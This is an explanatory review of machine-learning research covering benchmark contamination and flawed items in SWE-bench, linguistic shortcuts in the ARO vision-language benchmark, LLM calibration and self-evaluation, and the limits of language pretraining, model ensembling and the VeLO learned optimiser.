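Roberts and colleagues urged researchers to release benchmarks in stages instead of all at once. Three of the five (Roberts, Colin White and Samuel Dooley) later worked on LiveBench, which does something similar. "Live" benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding new questions, so evaluators can limit a test to questions that postdate the model's training cutoff. They also score answers objectively, which limits bias from a judge, as *Proof of Time* (2026) notes. New questions are always needed, because each new model with a later cutoff may have trained on more of the old ones.

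*InteractBench* (2026) reports no sharp drop for six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on competitive programming problems grouped by year. This is mildly reassuring, but grouping by year could hide a small drop, and even finding no drop at all would be weak evidence.

The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 after three experts had reviewed each problem. It stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

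One reason was faulty problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4%. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, before counting any faults in the other 362. Some tests required a specific implementation, such as a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems may have accounted for much of the remaining 19.1%.

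The other reason was contamination. OpenAI tested for it by using GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns per problem. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. This shows that the models had been exposed to those problems, but the test didn't measure how much the exposure raised their scores.

The two faults also interact, because a test that demands an unstated detail will fail a solution written from the description alone and pass a model that has memorized the detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

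OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks through memory, luck or lenient tests.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset. This would not prevent contamination, but buyers and researchers could see how much a score depends on doubtful problems. Security research has a similar problem. In a spotlight talk listed by NeurIPS, Leo Schwinn and colleagues warned that weak evaluations make defences for LLMs look more robust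 than they are.

### Choosing captions without the picture

The wrong answers to a test question can also give away the right one. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, studies ARO, a benchmark that tests whether models that handle both images and text can combine familiar concepts in new ways. The model has to choose the caption that matches a picture. In one example, the choices are "the plate is on the table" and "the table is on the plate".

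Anyone can answer that without looking, because tables are rarely on plates. The clue is a linguistic prior, a model's sense of which sentences are likely, whatever the image shows. To find out how far it could take a model, the team gave the captions alone to language models and scored each caption of *n* tokens as follows:

score = −[log Pr(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log Pr(*x*ₙ | *x*₁ … *x*ₙ₋₁)] / (*n* − 1)

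Each term is the log probability of a token given those before it, so a likely sentence gets a low score. The language model's answer was the caption with the lowest score. Even the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with about 117 million weights, beat all the tested versions of the vision-language models CLIP, BLIP and FLAVA on three of the four tasks:

| Task | Guessing | GPT-2, no image | Best vision-language model |
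|---|---|---|---|
| Word order (COCO images) | 20% | 95.3% | 47.7% |
| Word order (Flickr images) | 20% | 96.3% | 59.1% |
| Relations between objects | 50% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
| Attributes of objects | 50% | 76.6% | 88.6% |

The workshop programme listed the paper under a much stronger title, "Compositional Generalization in Vision-Language Models uses the Language Modality only", which the results don't support. They show that a model could do well on ARO without the image, but not that vision-language models actually ignore the image. If CLIP had relied only on the text, it would have scored much higher on word order.

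The team's own remedy makes this clearer. They kept only the items on which an average of three larger language models chose the wrong caption, about 15% of the total. On these the linguistic prior points to the wrong answer, so a model that depends on it should do worse. For attributes, the results were:

| Model | All items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.4% | 57.9% |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 63.2% | 60.4% |
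| NegCLIP | 74.9% | 61.7% |
| BLIP (best version) | 88.6% | 88.1% |

NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned with false captions in which two words or phrases were swapped. On the hard items it was barely better than CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning, so most of its extra gain, which had looked like learning to combine concepts, seems to come from recognising odd sentences. As with the animal images in Wöber's talk, high accuracy did not show what the model relied on. BLIP, however, did almost as well on the hard items as before, so the more cautious title in the proceedings is the accurate one.

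The remedy is a filtered version of ARO with a new metric, "hard test accuracy". Wu and colleagues call it a new benchmark in the proceedings abstract, but they called it a metric in a version for another 2023 workshop. The set of hard items depends on the language models used for filtering, and stronger models would leave a different set.

In 2025, researchers were still concerned about vision-language models that rely on one kind of input and neglect the other, which they called "modality collapse". But a low score on a test like ARO can also mislead. CLIP normally compares one summary of the whole image with one summary of the whole caption. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, instead matched regions of the image with segments of the caption. Performance improved greatly without any change to the pretrained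 parts of the model, so CLIP-type models probably encode more about how concepts combine than the usual test can detect.

### Measuring confidence

If a benchmark score can't be trusted, it would help to know which individual answers to trust. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer token, and researchers often treat the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

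The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.9, but it gets only 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. On the other 40 its average confidence is 0.6 and it gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.6. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the questions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

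Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, measured ECE in Meta's LLaMA models while varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. LLaMA-30B had these results on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative:

| Examples in prompt | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 0.083 |
| 1 | 93.0% | 0.163 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 0.112 |
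| 8 | 96.4% | 0.080 |

A single example made the model far more accurate but nearly doubled its calibration error, to 0.163. A model that is right 93% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 0.07 on average, so more than half of that error must come from underconfidence, which is fairly harmless compared with confident mistakes.

The results on reasoning tasks were more worrying. On Commonsense QA, where the model wrote an explanation before answering, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.048 with no examples in the prompt to 0.289 with eight, while accuracy rose from 35.6% to 65.3%. With larger models and more examples, a greater share of the wrong answers had high confidence scores. Fine-tuned chat models such as Vicuna were more accurate than the LLaMA models they were built on, but less well calibrated.

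According to the workshop abstract, there is a trade-off between performance and calibration, and standard corrections might help little. One such correction, temperature scaling, uses a single learned number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. On SST-2, the best variant cut the average ECE of LLaMA-2-7B only from 0.099 to 0.077.

A later version of the paper reports more encouraging results. It finds the trade-off mainly in prompts with fewer than four examples, although Commonsense QA doesn't fit that pattern. It also tests scaling-binning, which rescales the confidence scores, sorts them into bins and replaces each score with its bin's average. Fitting this method separately for each number of examples reduced the average ECE to 0.010 on SST-2, and from 0.203 to 0.094 on a harder dataset.

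### Deciding which answers to withhold

Jie Ren and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, a spotlight that also appears in the PMLR volume. They wanted a model to withhold its bad answers, but the probability of a long answer is a poor guide to its quality. They therefore asked the model to evaluate its own answers, either by comparing several candidates or by judging one at a time, and could include "None of the above" as an option. This turns a judgement about a long text into a choice between a few tokens, whose probabilities are easier to use.

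In tests with PaLM-2 and GPT-3, self-evaluation scores improved accuracy and tracked the quality of the answers better than the usual likelihood-based scores. The tests used TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong, and TL;DR, a summarisation task.

This is compatible with the LLaMA results, because withholding answers requires only that good answers tend to score higher than bad ones. The scores don't have to match the true chance of being right. A model that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5 is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.55 would separate the answers perfectly. A model that is right 69% of the time and always reports 0.69 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing between answers.

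Ren and colleagues' method relies on good calibration for single tokens, where the LLaMA study found large errors, so the two papers still conflict somewhat. But Ren and colleagues mainly claimed that single tokens are a better guide than whole answers, and they used different models. Someone who wants to withhold the worst tenth of a model's answers can use such scores as they are, but would have to check them against known answers first to guarantee that 95% of the rest are right.

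Self-checks also gave some information about hallucination. In a poster listed by NeurIPS, Ayush Agrawal and colleagues took book and article titles that language models had produced and asked the same models, in separate sessions, who wrote each work. The models often gave different names for an invented title but the same names for a real one. This check was only partly reliable. A simple search-engine query identified invented references reliably, so there is little reason to depend on self-checks where an outside check is that easy.

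## Cases where a large model or more compute did not help

One question in the theme statement was which important problems large models trained on large amounts of data would not solve. Three papers in the PMLR volume bear on that question, covering a pretrained language model, nine vision-language systems and an optimiser trained with an enormous amount of compute. In each case the researchers had good reason to expect a benefit and found little or none.

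### Pretrained language models in image generation

An autoregressive image generator works much like an LLM. A separate program, the image tokenizer, turns pictures into tokens, and the generator takes a caption as input and predicts the image tokens one at a time. A model already trained on language would seem to have an advantage, since it has learned what the words in the caption mean.

In *Pre-trained Language Models Do Not Help Auto-regressive Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, McKinzie and colleagues (2023) tested whether starting from a pretrained language model improves image generation. They took a model of about a billion weights, pretrained on 1.6 trillion tokens, added 16,384 image tokens to its vocabulary, and fine-tuned it on 134 million captioned images. Each image took up 1,024 tokens and each caption about 30. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design from random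 weights on the same captioned images.

The two models had almost the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) throughout 100 billion tokens of training. Their image quality was also almost the same, as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. The pretrained model scored 12.21 and the other 12.27 (lower is better).

The team then split the loss by token type. The pretrained model began with a much lower loss on caption tokens, but this advantage soon disappeared. It never had an advantage on image tokens.

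Zhang and colleagues' first explanation is that image tokens carry a different kind of meaning from words. When they removed the captions and trained on image tokens alone, pretraining still gave no advantage, and freezing any part of the pretrained weights made the loss worse. They also tried to match image tokens to words, but the closest words were mostly meaningless fragments, and starting from the matched tokens did not improve image generation. This is unsurprising if each token covers roughly 8 by 8 pixels, since a patch that small rarely corresponds to any word. They acknowledge that a tokenizer designed to line up with language might give a different result.

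The second explanation is that captions are simpler and easier to predict than ordinary text, so training on them does little to preserve a model's language ability. After 5 billion tokens, a twentieth of the training, the pretrained model could no longer complete a sentence about relativity sensibly, and it translated "cheese" into French as "I love cheese". But image tokens also outnumbered caption tokens by about 30 to 1, which could have caused the same loss, and the experiments did not separate the two causes.

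This second explanation accounts for the forgetting better than for the lack of improvement in the images. Perhaps the captions were so simple that the model with random weights could learn all the language it needed from them.

Many later models handle text and images in a single network. In *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide them into two groups. Emu3, Chameleon and Transfusion train on plain text and captioned images together, while SimpleAR and Tuna-2 start from pretrained Qwen language models. Joint training differs from the method that failed in 2023 because the plain text keeps the language ability in use. SimpleAR and Tuna-2 are closer to the 2023 experiment, but their success doesn't show that the pretrained weights helped, since that would require a comparison with the same model started from random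 weights.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues made that comparison, using about 100 million captioned images. Their measure, gFD, is also a distance from real images, so lower is better:

| Model and training | gFD |
|---|---|
| Halcyon-0.52B, captioned images only | 48.0 |
| Same budget, first 10% spent on plain text | 51.6 |
| Same budget, first 50% spent on plain text | 65.1 |
| Plain text first, then the full image training (1.5 times the compute) | 49.2 |
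| Qwen3-0.6B design, random weights | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, pretrained on 36 trillion text tokens | 47.8 |

Pretraining did not help in any of these runs. The team also tried a lower learning rate, in case large updates were overwriting the useful language weights, but the result was much worse, at 63.6.

In another experiment on this forgetting, they spent 10% of the training on writing captions for images. When captioning came first and image generation followed, the model ended with a captioning loss of 18.4, the same as a model never trained on captioning. When they mixed the two tasks throughout, the captioning loss was 1.1 and the images were about as good as before. So a model can keep both abilities if its training data keeps including both tasks, as it does for the jointly trained models.

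The 2023 finding has therefore held up, and the combined models do not refute it. Diffusion models with a separate text encoder provide some contrary evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that Imagen, a Google system of this kind, improved more from a larger text encoder than from a larger image generator. But in the 2026 experiments, an autoregressive generator improved only from 66.7 to 63.3 when its text encoder grew from 0.11 to 1.22 billion weights.

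Both papers used fairly small models and low-resolution images. Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on the loss, while Chandrasegaran and colleagues measured image quality and how well the images matched their descriptions. Pretraining might matter more for a request such as "the flag of the country where Chopin was born", which requires a fact that captions may not supply.

### Choosing among nine vision-language systems

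Ensembling, or combining several models, is an old way to improve accuracy that works best when the models make different mistakes. *How (not) to ensemble LVLMs for VQA* (Alazraki, Castrejon et al., 2023) tests it on Encyclopedic-VQA, a benchmark of detailed questions about things in pictures, such as a particular species of bird.

The nine systems used three models (PaLI, PaLM and GPT-3), each in three ways. One version added a caption of the picture to the prompt, another used Google Lens to identify the subject and added text from its Wikipedia article, and the third added nothing. PaLM with Lens was the best single system, answering 48.8% of the questions correctly. At least one of the nine systems was right on 67.0% of the questions.

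That 67.0% is an oracle score, which assumes a chooser that always picks a correct answer if there is one, so it overstates what a real chooser can achieve. Suppose two models each get 50 out of 100 questions right. On 30 questions both are right, and on 40 others only one of them is. The oracle scores 70 because it picks the right model on all 40. A chooser that guesses will pick the right model on about 20 of the 40 and score about 50, the same as either model alone. One that picks the right model 60% of the time will score about 54.

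Lucky guesses also raise the oracle score. On yes-or-no questions, nine models answering at random would have an oracle score of 99.8%. Lucky guesses are rarer on open questions like those in Encyclopedic-VQA, but a correct answer still helps only if the method for choosing among answers can identify it. *Black-box Model Ensembling for Textual and Visual Question Answering via Information Fusion* (2024) calls the oracle score the performance of "an ideal ensemble model", but this is true only of an ensemble that already has access to the correct answers.

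Alazraki and colleagues first combined nine systems by majority vote, which scored 45.3%, lower than the best single system. Six of the nine had no Wikipedia text, so poorly informed systems could outvote the better ones.

Next they tried the models' own probabilities on a sample of 1,000 questions, using only the three systems with Lens. The best of these systems scored 49.4%, and the oracle score was 57.5%. Taking the answer with the highest probability gave 49.2%, as did a vote weighted by probability. A logistic regression trained to weigh the three probabilities reached 50.6%.

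Temperature scaling cut GPT-3's expected calibration error from 0.272 to 0.127 and PaLI's from 0.121 to 0.039, but choosing by the corrected probabilities worked no better, so poor calibration was not the main obstacle. Choosing well requires scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee.

Asking the models how confident they were also failed. With one wording, PaLM's answers were right 56% of the time when it rated itself "very confident" and 67% when it rated itself "confident". With another, it was most accurate when it rated itself "unconfident". The share of answers that PaLI endorsed ranged from 17% to 65%, depending on the wording of the yes-or-no question. In another paper at the workshop, Ren and colleagues had more success with self-evaluation, but they used the probabilities of the answer options, whereas this team used the option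 the model wrote.

The team then brought in a larger model, PaLM 2-L-IT, as an outside evaluator. When it simply chose from the list of answers, it never got above 43% in preliminary tests. It did better when it checked how each system had reached its answer. For a system with Lens, the evaluator checked whether Lens had found anything, whether the find was the right kind of thing (a bird, for a question about a bird), and whether the answer agreed with the article. If an answer failed, the evaluator went on to the next system in a fixed order. This cascade was the team's best method:

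| Method, on the full test set | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine systems | 45.3% |
| Best single system, PaLM with Lens | 48.8% |
| PaLM with Lens, or with a caption if Lens finds nothing | 52.4% |
| The evaluator model answering by itself, with Lens | 52.7% |
| Cascade of all nine systems | 53.2% |
| Cascade of the six systems with Lens or a caption | 53.4% |
| Oracle | 67.0% |

The cascade gained 4.6 points, about a quarter of the gap to the oracle, but even this overstates the method's value. The evaluator usually rejected an answer because Lens had found nothing, and a simple rule that checks for this captures 3.6 of the 4.6 points. The cascade also scored only 0.7 points higher than the evaluator model did when it answered the questions itself with Lens.

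Later work combines models without choosing between their finished answers. In *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), a helper model annotates the picture before the main model, GPT-4V, answers. On LLaVA-Bench, where scores are relative to a reference answer and can exceed 100, GPT-4V scored 102.0 without help, 103.3 with annotations from CLIP, 103.6 with annotations from a model called LLaVA, and 104.8 with both. The gain is small and comes from one benchmark, but it suggests that one model can improve another's answers by supplying information.

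### VeLO and its 4,000 TPU-months

An optimiser is the rule that changes a model's weights during training. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The simplest optimiser then applies this rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Adam, the usual choice for large models, also keeps running averages of past gradients. People designed both rules by hand, and users have to tune the learning rate and other settings (hyperparameters) for each new problem.

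A learned optimiser replaces the rule with a small neural network *U*, which has weights *θ* of its own:

new weight = old weight − *U*(gradient, other information; *θ*)

In meta-training, researchers search for a good *θ* by letting the network train another model, checking how well that model performs, adjusting *θ*, and repeating the process on many different tasks. This takes a lot of compute because each adjustment requires complete training runs, or at least long stretches of them.

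Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained *VeLO*, a learned optimizer, on a far larger scale than anyone before them, using between 1,000 and 4,000 accelerators for about four weeks. Its network's inputs include the gradients, the current loss and the fraction of the training run completed. Metz and colleagues said that VeLO needed no hyperparameter tuning.

Their main evidence came from 83 small tasks. VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, and on about half, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same training loss. VeLO also beat NAdamW, a relative of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks, even when NAdamW's settings were tuned with 1,000 trials per task. These tasks resembled the ones in meta-training, and each took less than an hour on a single accelerator. VeLO also matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on five of six larger problems from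 MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks.

VeLO's developers reported that it fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs of more than about 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it did worse than an untuned version of Adafactor, a hand-designed optimiser.

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO independently on the MLCommons suite and disputed three of the claims:

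- VeLO has a critical hyperparameter that users need to tune for each problem.
- It does not necessarily find better solutions than its competitors.
- It does not reduce the training loss faster than they do.

The original paper partly supports the first finding. A user has to set the length of a run in advance, and VeLO performs poorly if the run continues past that length. Many runs on a language model with 100 million weights failed until Metz and colleagues added weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large. They conceded that this gave VeLO a hyperparameter to tune.

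The other two findings conflict more directly with the original results. The two teams followed different protocols, which may explain part of the disagreement. In Rezk and colleagues' tests, VeLO also scored better on the time needed to reach a validation target (a set level of performance on data kept out of training) than on training loss. That matters to users, who mostly care about new data. Still, an optimiser that took this much compute to train has to be clearly better on many problems to justify it, and the independent test did not show that VeLO was.

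The VeLO team seems not to have published a direct reply. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), co-written by James Harrison of the VeLO team, states that learned optimisers often do worse than comparable hand-designed ones. It attributes this to meta-training that concentrates on the early part of a run, and proposes restarting more often from later points, where failures tend to occur.

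Training a learned optimiser now takes much less compute. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained one in 4.5 GPU-hours on four simple tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images, whereas VeLO had taken about 2.9 million TPU-hours. Celo2 still beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW, the version of Adam now in common use, on a language model with 1.3 billion weights.

Part of the improvement came from having Celo2 learn only the direction of each update. The user has to tune the overall size, as with Adam. Celo2 also rescales every update to a standard size, which keeps it stable on models far larger than those in its meta-training. It therefore gives up the goal of an optimiser without hyperparameters, but its success suggests that VeLO was limited more by its design than by a lack of compute.

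The best hand-designed optimisers remain hard to beat. After less than seven GPU-hours of meta-training, an improved Celo2 from Huang and colleagues outperformed Muon, a strong recent hand-designed optimiser, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Long runs have become less of a problem, at least for small models. The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) was meta-trained only on 160-step runs but stayed stable for 250,000 steps on two tiny language models. On one of them, it beat Adam in two of three runs.

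VeLO was also hard for most people to use because it depended on JAX, a less common machine learning framework. *PyLO*, by Janson, Thérien and colleagues, has since brought learned optimisers to PyTorch, which is more popular.

### Segment Anything in two roles

Two other papers at the workshop used Segment Anything, a model that traces the outlines of shapes in images, with opposite results. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model and a dataset of over a billion outlines on 11 million images. The model finds shapes without naming them, so it can outline a dog but does not label it "dog".

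In semantic segmentation, a model assigns every pixel to a class such as "dog" or "sofa", so it must both outline objects and name them. In a poster listed by NeurIPS, adding Segment Anything to two standard segmentation models brought no significant gain. Such models normally learn from images in which people have labelled every pixel, so they already draw fairly good outlines. Many of their remaining mistakes are probably wrong names, and a sharper outline does not help if the model has called a sofa a chair.

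The other paper dealt with images whose annotations say what they contain, such as "contains a dog", but not where it is. The usual approach is to train a classifier on these annotations and see which parts of the image most affect its decision. This gives a rough patch for each class, often covering only part of the object. *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Enhanced Pseudo Labels for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses the patches to select and combine outlines from Segment Anything, then labels each outline with the class of its patch. Since the annotations already named the objects, only accurate outlines were missing, and adding them produces much better labels for training a segmentation model.
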